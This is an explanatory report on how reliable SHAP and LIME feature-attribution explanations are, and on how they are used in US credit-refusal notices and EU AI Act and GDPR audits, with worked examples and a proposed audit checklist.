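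A dataset counts toward the rate if even one pair among hundreds is unstable, even if neither input matters much to the model. This may partly explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest. The figure therefore shows that unstable pairs are common, but gives little indication of how much of a typical ranking would change. Caraker and colleagues think the true share is higher because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs, but they give two different estimates of the survey's power to detect one, 32% and about 60%. The survey covers only boosted trees, so its rates don't carry over to linear models.

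Correlation between two inputs isn't enough on its own to make their order of importance vary between models. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and 48% of models ranked them in the opposite order from the majority. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order never changed.

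Conditional SHAP might seem to solve the problem, since it spreads credit across correlated inputs. For a case where both inputs are 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the two versions give these values for x₁ and x₂:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ | 2 and 1 | 1.55 and 1.45 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 and 2 | 1.45 and 1.55 |

Conditional SHAP shrinks the difference between the two inputs' importances by a factor of ten, so their sizes become much more stable, but their order still reverses. This agrees with Caraker and colleagues' proof that the theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when the two inputs have equal effects and play the same causal role.

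Their experiments on inputs with unequal effects are less informative. They note that the software setting they used doesn't exactly compute conditional SHAP. Their results also conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the ranking changes in 48% of cases in one table and in none in another.

### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models and averages each input's absolute SHAP values across them. This changes the explanation but not the model in use. When two inputs are too close in importance to separate reliably, DASH reports them as tied.

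On artificial data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, the rate at which correlated pairs changed order fell from between 16% and 19% for single models to between 3% and 4% for averages of 25. The paper's summary promises a rate below 1% with 25 models, but some pairs need many more. For the two breast-cancer measurements the rate was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. The number required for a 5% rate is about

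2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the two inputs' average importances and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. The closer two inputs are in importance, the more models it takes to put them in order, and if they are exactly equal no number is enough.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses the order within a group of interchangeable inputs. Averaging can also make an explanation less faithful to the model in use. If a lender's current model relies on income and ignores spending, an explanation that ranks the two equally is wrong about that model, even if it is right about the average of many retrained ones. The paper doesn't count a tie as an error, since a tie doesn't assert an order. But its formal definition of a faithful ranking requires income to come first whenever it matters more in the model. A tie is unfaithful under that definition,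 so faithfulness and stability conflict even when completeness isn't required.

The theorem assumes only that training can produce both orders. Other results in the paper rely on a simplified account of how boosted trees divide their splits between correlated inputs. One of these results is that the favoured input of a pair gets 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the other, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, the ratio of splits at that correlation was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The proof that averaging gives interchangeable inputs equal importance also assumes that each input is favoured in equally many models, which will be only roughly true of a real set of 25 models.

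### From the model to the world

Researchers often use SHAP to learn about the world, for example which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. Wang and colleagues tested this use by checking whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative strength of each input's effect on the outcome in simulated data, where they knew the true effects.

The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted accurately. Among the data properties tested, correlation between inputs was the most important cause of these errors. Explanations of inaccurate models were unreliable, but accuracy didn't guarantee correct explanations, because equally accurate models could rely on different inputs.

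Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, agreement between the explanations was a good sign that the explanations matched the true effects, especially the effects' relative strength. Agreement between the models' predictions was much less informative. They recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, then testing them by other means.

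Comparing models can reveal that the data don't determine which of two correlated inputs matters more, but it can't reveal a suppressor variable. In the disease example, every accurate linear model has to subtract 3 for men, so all their explanations would show that being male lowers the score. A researcher who took this consistency as evidence about who gets the disease would be wrong.

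## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must be able to tell them why. The reasons must come from the inputs the lender's model actually used, whether or not those inputs cause people to default. Regulators accept more than one method of choosing the reasons, and two accepted methods can rank the same applicant's reasons in opposite orders, even on a scorecard that anyone can read.

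### The duty to give specific reasons

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. Under the current text, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A refusal notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

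*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the notice may cite only factors in that system and may not omit any principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

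These rules make some explanation errors more serious than others. A magnitude error matters only if it changes the order of the inputs, because the notice contains no numbers. Regulation B doesn't require the reasons to appear in order of importance, but a lender with 30 inputs and room for four reasons has to rank the inputs to choose four. An order error can therefore leave out a principal reason. A sign error can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal, and the applicant may have no way of noticing. Someone with a long credit record who reads "length of credit history" would probably conclude that the record was too short.

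Some refusals don't come from a model. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, it has to disclose the bankruptcy, and running SHAP on its scoring model would not reveal that rule. If a lender uses a purchased credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose up to four of the key factors behind the score (five in some cases), but the CFPB doesn't accept these as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

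### Reading reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each input according to the range its value falls in, then adds them up, so it is an additive model in which each input's contribution is a step function. The lender approves any applicant whose total reaches the pass mark.

Suppose a lender requires 100 points to approve credit. An applicant gets 20 points for payment history, 35 for debt and 10 for the age of their accounts, for a total of 65. Measured from zero, all three contributions are positive, so none counts against the applicant. The applicant got the fewest points for account age, but everyone may get few points for it. To find reasons for the refusal, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else.

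The CFPB says a lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Debt | 35 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
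| Account age | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Total | 65 | 110 | 45 | 102 | 37 |

Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives payment history, account age and debt as the reasons, in that order. The order is reversed when the comparison is with applicants near the pass mark. A lender that gives two reasons would list payment history and account age under the first method, and debt and account age under the second. Both notices comply with the commentary and describe the scorecard correctly.

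A scorecard has no interactions, so the shortfalls are marginal SHAP values with their signs reversed. The SHAP values are −20, −10 and −15 when the background data includes all applicants, and −10, −15 and −12 when it includes only those near the pass mark. The two official methods are therefore two choices of baseline, and a lender that uses SHAP also chooses a baseline when it selects background data.

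The choice matters more often when the two sets of averages are further apart. In the example, applicants near the pass mark average 10 points less than all applicants for payment history and 5 points more for debt. Switching to the near-pass comparison reduces every applicant's shortfall for history by 10 points and increases the one for debt by 5. History ranks above debt under both methods only if its shortfall against all applicants is more than 15 points larger than debt's. Here it is 10 points larger, so the order changes.

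The choice of average can also change the sign of a feature's contribution. An applicant with 47 points for debt is 2 points above the average for all applicants but 3 points below the average for those near the pass mark, so debt is a possible reason for refusal only in the second comparison.

The near-pass comparison seems more useful to someone who plans to reapply, because it shows how they differ from people who were barely approved. But it doesn't guarantee a route to approval. If the applicant in the table matched the near-pass averages on debt and account age, the top two reasons, they would gain 27 points and reach only 92.

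### Which versions of SHAP and LIME fit the rules

The CFPB also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. On a scorecard, exact marginal SHAP meets this test if the background data consist of either all applicants or only applicants near the pass mark. Other versions of SHAP and some versions of LIME could fail it.

Marginal SHAP is safer for refusal notices than conditional SHAP, which can assign importance to inputs that the model ignores. A notice based on conditional SHAP could therefore cite a factor that the lender never scored, which the commentary forbids.

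With binning turned off, LIME returns the same numbers for every case on a linear model, so every refused applicant would get the same reasons. The lender from the first section gives 2 points per job year and 1 per customer year. If it requires at least 9 points, it refuses someone with 1 job year and 5 customer years, who scores 7. Compared with the average applicant, this person loses 6 points on job years and gains 4 on customer years. LIME without bins gives 2 for job years and 3 for customer years, so it ranks customer years first even though they raised this person's score.

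Default LIME comes closer to the official methods, but its bins can still put two inputs in the wrong order.

The rule's requirements are less clear for models with interactions. Both official methods use the applicant's score for each factor, but a boosted-tree model has no separate score for income or debt. SHAP is a natural extension because it reduces to the official calculation when there are no interactions. But the commentary gives no reason to prefer dividing interactions equally, as SHAP does, over dividing them another way.

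### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the Bureau reminded lenders in a footnote to "validate the accuracy" of post-hoc explanation methods that approximate a model, but the circular didn't specify how. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) addressed whether lenders that use artificial intelligence may rely on the checklist of reasons in the Bureau's sample forms.

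The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on April 2, 2026.

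The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the amendments removed the test for disparate impact (lending policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programs. None of these changes concerns refusal notices.

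Lenders that use SHAP or LIME for their notices therefore still have to give accurate reasons, although the Bureau has withdrawn its explicit reminder to validate the method. They may face less scrutiny from the Bureau, which announced in the same Federal Register notice that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires. The Bureau noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

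### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Blattner, Stark and colleagues ran the most extensive test of explanation tools under these rules, as a joint project of Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center. They tested tools from seven technology companies and their own implementations of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, using credit bureau data on a representative sample of American consumers from 2009 to 2017.

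The researchers built four models of default risk: a logistic regression, a small neural network with few inputs, and two models with hundreds of inputs each (boosted trees and a larger neural network). Four of the companies also supplied their own models. The study covered refusal notices, disparate impact, and the management of risks from the models.

For refusal notices, the researchers measured fidelity, meaning whether a tool picked inputs that really were related to the refusal. They used two kinds of test:

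- Similar applicants: if other people resemble a refused applicant on the inputs that the tool picked, does the model tend to refuse them too?
- Changed inputs: if those inputs change in the applicant's favor, does the predicted risk of default fall by more than it does for randomly chosen inputs, or for inputs closely correlated with the ones picked?

The comparison with correlated inputs is the more demanding, because a tool gains no advantage from merely finding the right group of inputs.

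Some tools passed both kinds of test on simple and complex models. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even than inputs picked at random. Tools with poor fidelity did poorly on simple models too, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex ones. Blattner and colleagues found no tool that performed best on every task or in all three areas of regulation.

The test that changes inputs also needs a baseline, because someone has to decide how far to move each input. In the scorecard example, one method's top two reasons were debt and account age, and the other's were payment history and account age. Moving the listed inputs to the near-pass averages adds 27 points for the first list and 22 for the second. Moving them to the averages for all applicants adds 25 and 35. Each list does better when the test uses the same baseline as the method that produced it.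 A low score can therefore reflect a different definition of importance, though that would be a weak explanation for a tool that does no better than random choice.

Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks. But one of their models was a logistic regression, and comparing a tool's output with that model's exact contributions would show whether the tool was accurate on that model, not just better than the other tools.

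### Many inputs and four reasons

Blattner and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning whether different tools picked the same inputs for the same applicant. Tools with high fidelity mostly agreed, particularly once the researchers allowed for correlations between inputs. On the complex models, much of the remaining disagreement arose because the data split a person's history into finer categories. A traditional model might have one input for past mortgage delinquency, while a complex model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools could pick different inputs from that set and still identify the same problem. Most disagreements between the high-fidelity tools disappeared when the researchers compared broader groups of inputs.

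Lenders group inputs in a similar way when they write notices refusing credit. They translate the model's inputs into reason codes, short standard phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A model may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the lender has to reduce them to about four phrases.

Grouping related inputs can change the reasons a lender gives. Suppose an applicant's SHAP values are −6 for income, −5 for debt, −4 for each of three late-payment inputs, and −3 for account age. If the lender ranks the inputs individually and lists the top four, income comes first, late payments take third and fourth place, and account age is left out. If the lender first adds up the late-payment values, they total −12 and become the leading reason, and account age takes fourth place. SHAP suits this grouping because its values are shares of one total, so a lender can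 add them.

The study did not test this translation, because the credit bureau had required the researchers to mask the descriptions of some inputs. It shows how well the tools produce the values used to write a notice, but a lender could still turn correct values into a misleading phrase.

Blattner and colleagues also tested whether the tools gave refused applicants a feasible path to approval within a year. Even with the best tools, changing only a few inputs was unlikely to overturn a refusal, but changing broader groups of related inputs could provide a plausible path. As the scorecard example shows, changing a few inputs can fail even when the explanation is correct, because an applicant may fall short on several inputs with no one or two of them accounting for the whole gap.

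### When a language model scores the loan

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to check the reasons that language models gave for their own predictions. They gave three small open language models the details of Lending Club loans and asked for the probability that each borrower would repay. They compared the results with those of a boosted-tree model built with LightGBM and trained on the same kind of data, about 396,000 loans with 21 inputs each. They also asked the language models to explain their estimates and to judge whether each input would help an application, hurt it or make no difference.

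The language models ranked the inputs differently from LightGBM, and the explanations they gave often disagreed with their SHAP values. A lender that copied a language model's stated reasons into a refusal notice would risk citing factors that had little to do with the score. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to today's much stronger models.

AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP as the standard without testing it. Querying a language model is slow, so they estimated each explanation from four random orders of the inputs and five background cases that summarized the data. This took about 440 queries per loan, compared with their estimate of about 2,205 for KernelSHAP. A language model's output probably depends on many interactions between inputs, so four orders may give noisy SHAP values, which could explain some of the disagreement. They also described LightGBM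 as a transparent and interpretable baseline, though they allowed it up to 10,000 trees, far too many for a person to read.

The inputs also raise a legal difficulty, because they include the grade that Lending Club assigned to each loan. If SHAP ranked the grade first, a lender could hardly give it as the reason for a refusal, since a poor grade is much like a failure to reach a qualifying score. The lender would have to find out which facts about the borrower led to the grade.

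### Interpretable models or tested tools

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex models after the fact. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argued that interpretable models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as most credit data.

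The first argument applies most directly to methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. SHAP values divide one prediction among the inputs and aren't meant to reproduce the model's behavior in other cases. The division can be arithmetically exact while leaving out how the inputs interact. A refusal notice is also a summary, so omissions alone don't rule out using these methods. The greater difficulty is that a lender using a complex model has no scorecard to check whether the summary gives the right reasons.

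Lenders can test the second argument on their own data. Blattner and colleagues see potential for machine learning to widen access to credit by identifying more applicants who are likely to repay. A lender that gives up a more accurate model could refuse some of those applicants. But Blattner and colleagues did not assess the value of inherently interpretable models, so their study can't show whether a lender needs a complex model to get that benefit.

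Even interpretable models can give unstable reasons for refusing credit. The scorecard is fully transparent, yet its reasons reverse when the baseline changes. Retraining can also change the leading reason when inputs are correlated. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model whose leading reason alternates between income and the debt-to-income ratio.

Rudin's position seems stronger for refusal notices when an interpretable model predicts about as well as a complex one, because the lender can calculate each shortfall exactly instead of estimating it. If a complex model is clearly more accurate, the findings of Blattner and colleagues support using a post-hoc tool that has passed tests on that model, but not an untested one.

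A lender that takes this route can first run the tool on its old scorecard, using the same background data, and check that it reproduces the known shortfalls. Passing wouldn't prove the tool works on the complex model, but failing would be a good reason to reject the tool or change its settings. The lender should also settle on a comparison group before it sees any cases. Otherwise its staff could switch between two acceptable groups to keep an awkward reason off a particular applicant's notice.

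## Audits under European Union law

European Union law requires explanations of some automated decisions but specifies neither a method for producing them nor a standard for their accuracy. An auditor who relies on SHAP or LIME therefore has to choose an accuracy test as well as run it. The two most important laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data.

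### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals among its high-risk uses. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger fundamental rights, and, where applicable, the system's ability to supply information that explains its output. "Accuracy" here refers to the system's predictions, not its explanations.

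Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone who faces a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right applies even if an employee made the final decision.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include creditworthiness assessment, as the law firm Cobalt notes. The amendment did not change Article 86. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, obligations that the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

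Article 86 may have little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Under the amended Article 111, if a system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes significantly from then on. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.) Read literally, Article 111 would leave a bank's unchanged credit model outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

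The Act doesn't require outside audits of credit models either. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessment bodies, so the provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), concerned a woman whose mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

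The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

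The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation must be faithful to the model, though the Court set no test of faithfulness. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment used unequal weights, its statement about equal weighting would not be enough.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value, which together amount to a scorecard. The company would also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't require this list.

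Instead, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender from the first section, which gives 2 points per job year and 1 per customer year, requires 12 points. The applicant with 3 job years and 5 customer years scores 11, so another six months in the job or another year as a customer would have been enough. Her SHAP values, −2 for job years and +4 for customer years, don't show this directly. The lender can work out the required change from the coefficients if the rule is linear, but with a complex model it has to change the inputs and run the model again.

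### What supervisors say about SHAP and LIME

Financial supervisors mention SHAP and LIME by name but treat them as aids with known weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the issue in *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), although the views are their own. They warn that explanations can be inaccurate, can change sharply after small changes to the data, and may not hold for a broader population, and that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading.

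Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that one explanation method may not be enough for a complex model, and that regulators may need to require several. Several methods help only if the auditor knows what each one computes. SHAP and LIME without bins should give different numbers even on a linear model, so disagreement between them is not a sign of an error.

A footnote in the paper describes LIME incorrectly, as changing risk factors slightly and giving higher weights to those whose outputs are more similar to the original. LIME weights the altered copies of the case, not the risk factors, by their closeness to the original.

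According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests in its July 2025 guidance that insurers could use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are too limited.

Its example of a SHAP explanation for a customer attributes 40% of an insurance premium to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. Percentages like these omit the sign of each contribution and the baseline it is measured from. For the applicant with 3 job years and 5 customer years, the SHAP values of −2 and +4 would become 33% for job years and 67% for customer years. Contributions measured from zero would give 55% and 45%. Neither set of percentages shows that the applicant's below-average job years lowered the score relative to the average applicant's.

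Outside finance, the European Medicines Agency says companies should use metrics such as SHAP and LIME when reviewing and monitoring black-box models, as Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues report in *Rule of Thumb* (2026). In finance, the BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) aims to build a prototype that would let supervisors check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' models themselves.

### What the traffic-light thresholds would pass

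With no official accuracy standard, researchers have proposed their own. Bhaumik and colleagues designed theirs for assessments under the AI Act, which was still a draft at the time:

| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.8 or more | 0.3 to 0.8 | Below 0.3 |
| Unexplained probability | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
| Wrong signs | 10% or less | 10% to 20% | Above 20% |

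SHAP scored green for order and signs in all four regions of the study's insurance test. Yet the study concluded that SHAP and LIME fail to give the correct order of importance, a stricter verdict than its own thresholds gave.

The threshold for order becomes very lenient when a model has many inputs. Suppose an explanation moves the most important of n inputs to last place and keeps the others in the right order. The misplaced input is off by n − 1 positions and each of the others by one, which gives

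rank correlation = 1 − 6 / (n + 1)

If an explanation ranks the most important input last but keeps the others in the correct order, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is −0.5 for a model with three inputs, which is well within the red range. The correlation rises to 0.8 with 29 inputs, which counts as green, and to 0.97 with 200. A credit model with 200 inputs could therefore pass even if every explanation ranked the most important input last.

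An explanation can also pass all three checks while reversing the two most important reasons. For example, a model might have 20 inputs, and an applicant's income might add 1 to the log-odds of approval while debt subtracts 1. Suppose the explanation is correct except that it swaps these two signs. Only 10% of the signs are wrong, which is rated green. The rank correlation is still 1 because the ranking uses absolute sizes. The two errors cancel in the total, so no probability is unexplained. If the applicant were refused, they would read that income had hurt their application and debt had helped it.

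Averaging over people can hide errors concentrated in one group. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, and the explanations reverse every sign for its members but none for anyone else, the average share of reversed signs is again 10%.

Rare errors may not appear in the sample. Bhaumik and colleagues drew 50 people at a time. If a serious error affects 1% of people, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. An auditor needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

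An audit would be more useful if it reported the share of people whose explanations give the wrong main reasons, that share within each protected group, and the worst individual cases. A poor score doesn't prove that the method failed, since a correct SHAP explanation can score badly against contributions measured from a different baseline.

At least one threshold in the framework is impossible to meet, because a green light requires variance inflation factors below 1.0 and the lowest possible value is 1.

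### Proxy discrimination and the training seed

Proxy discrimination occurs when a model disadvantages a protected group through an input that stands in for group membership, such as a postcode. An auditor might look for it by ranking the inputs by SHAP value and checking whether the suspected proxy is near the top.

Caraker and colleagues argue that such audits are unreliable when inputs are correlated because, by their theorem, no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. For example, random choices in training could alone determine whether a lender's model relies mainly on income or on a correlated postcode. The lender could then pass or fail an audit by chance, even with the same data and training procedure. They call the result a coin flip, although the odds are even only when the inputs are interchangeable.

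The argument applies to the training procedure more than to a particular model. Once a lender deploys a model, its seed is fixed, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model. If that model relies on postcode, the lender cannot defend it by arguing that another seed might have produced a different model.

A bigger problem with such audits is that a ranking of inputs is weak evidence about discrimination. Suppose members of a protected group average 0.5 lower than other applicants on income and 1 lower on postcode, with both inputs on a common scale. Their scores would average 2 points lower under a model that computes 2 × income + postcode, and 2.5 points lower under one that computes income + 2 × postcode. An auditor who looks only at the top-ranked input would flag only the model that gives postcode more weight, but comparing the groups'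 scores reveals a large gap in both.

For checking whether a ranking is stable, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models. The auditor takes the average difference in importance between two inputs and divides it by its standard error:

Z = average difference / (standard deviation across models / √number of models)

A pair of inputs counts as unstable if Z is below 1.96. When there are many models, a pair can pass this test even though individual models often disagree about which input ranks higher. For example, if the average difference is half its standard deviation, 25 models give Z = 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, so the pair passes. But if the differences follow a bell curve, about 31% of individual models rank the two inputs in the opposite order. The test shows only whether the ranking averaged over many models is settled, so an auditor of a single model should also report how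 often individual models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that this instability is a known and foreseeable circumstance that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii) of the AI Act. That provision covers circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, but models that rank their inputs differently can be equally accurate, so the next provision, on risks to fundamental rights, seems a better fit.

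### Auditing through an imitation model

Outside auditors often can't query the system they want to examine. A common workaround is to collect examples of its inputs and outputs, train an imitation model on them, and run SHAP or LIME on the imitation. This adds a source of error, because the imitation may work differently from the original even when it makes similar predictions.

Rawal and colleagues tested the workaround by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings that The Markup, a news organisation, had carried out. They trained five imitation models on listings collected from Amazon's site. Three were logistic regressions and two were random forests, one with The Markup's settings and one with the software's defaults. The five models' accuracy on test cases ranged from 69% to 72%.

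The explanations differed much more than the accuracy did. For The Markup's version, SHAP ranked whether the product was an Amazon brand as the most important feature and the product's reviews as the second. SHAP gave different importances for the forest with default settings, which was equally accurate. LIME's results also varied with the choice of imitation. Amazon could therefore dispute such an audit by pointing to another imitation that is just as accurate but yields a different explanation.

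Two equally accurate models can still make different predictions. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are each right 69% of the time could disagree on up to 62% of cases. Some of the variation may therefore come from imitations that behave differently, rather than from ones that behave similarly but have different inner workings. An audit of this kind should at least report how often the imitation's predictions match the real system's, and how often equally accurate imitations match each other.

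Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative method, Rule of Thumb. It fits one additive model to the system's recorded outputs and hides inputs at random during the fitting, so the model learns to make the best estimate from whichever inputs remain. An input's importance is how much its value changes the estimate. The method needs no new queries to the system. On the Amazon data, it too ranked Amazon's own brands first, but it also gave high importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the imitation models had not revealed.

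Rule of Thumb measures how well an input predicts the system's output, not whether the system uses that input. Take the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂, and suppose both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. If the fitting hides each input half the time and minimises squared error, the result is

0.81x₁ + 0.48x₂

The input that the model doesn't use gets more than half the weight of the one it uses. Amazon's system might likewise use something correlated with the seller's identity rather than the identity itself. The finding is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the system favours products sold by Amazon.

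The two definitions can even give the same feature opposite signs. Rawal and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction for a 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset. SHAP and Rule of Thumb both ranked glucose first, but age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

Rawal and colleagues suggest their method could help enforce the AI Act, because Article 74 doesn't always give regulators full access to a model. The article does entitle regulators to documentation and datasets, and to source code as a last resort. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a court or data protection authority can also see information that a company considers a trade secret. If auditors can query the real model, they have no reason to explain an imitation of it.

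### What an audit should record and test

An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, so an audit report has to record the choices behind the explanation. Without that record, nobody can tell an error from a difference in how importance is defined, as happened with the insurance model.

| Item | What to state | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Output scale | Score, probability or log-odds | Do the SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output on that scale? |
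| Baseline | Zero, the average case or a named comparison group, with the reason for choosing it | Which main reasons or signs change under another defensible baseline? |
| Background data | Source, date, size and method of selection | Do the results hold for a fresh sample? |
| Correlation | Marginal or conditional SHAP, and which inputs are strongly correlated | Does the output change when the auditor changes only the input in question? |
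| Software settings | Version, number of samples, any limit on the number of inputs, and LIME's bins and kernel width | Do the results settle as the number of samples grows? |
| Repeat runs | Random seeds and number of runs | How often do the main reasons change? |

Repeat runs should vary one thing at a time, because a single figure for "stability" would mix three sources of variation. Explaining the same prediction again with the same background data measures the noise in SHAP or LIME. Drawing new background data measures the effect of the comparison group. Retraining the model shows whether the explanation would still hold for the next version.

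The auditor should also try the explanation tool on an interpretable model:

1. Train a logistic regression on the same data as the complex model, with the same columns.
2. Calculate the correct answer under the tool's own definition. For marginal SHAP on log-odds, it is the coefficient times the distance from the background average. For LIME without bins, it is the coefficient times the input's standard deviation.
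3. Run the tool with the settings planned for the complex model.
4. Compare every number for every person, and report the largest difference as well as the average.

For SHAP, the tool should receive the log-odds directly, without KernelSHAP's logit setting, which averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Once the definitions are aligned, SHAP's values should match the correct ones almost exactly. A rank correlation of 0.8, which Bhaumik and colleagues would mark green, would then be a clear sign of an error.

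Passing this trial shows that the software, the settings and the auditor's calculations work on a model without interactions. KernelSHAP can explain such a model correctly from a small sample of input subsets, so the trial doesn't show whether the sample is large enough for a model with interactions. The auditor can make the trial harder by adding a few products of two inputs to the logistic regression's log-odds. The exact Shapley values of each product require only four averages: with neither input known, with each one known alone, and with both known.

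Even the harder trial can't show that an explanation of a complex model is correct. Boosted trees or a neural network may contain larger interactions among more inputs. They may also behave erratically on the unrealistic input combinations that marginal SHAP creates.
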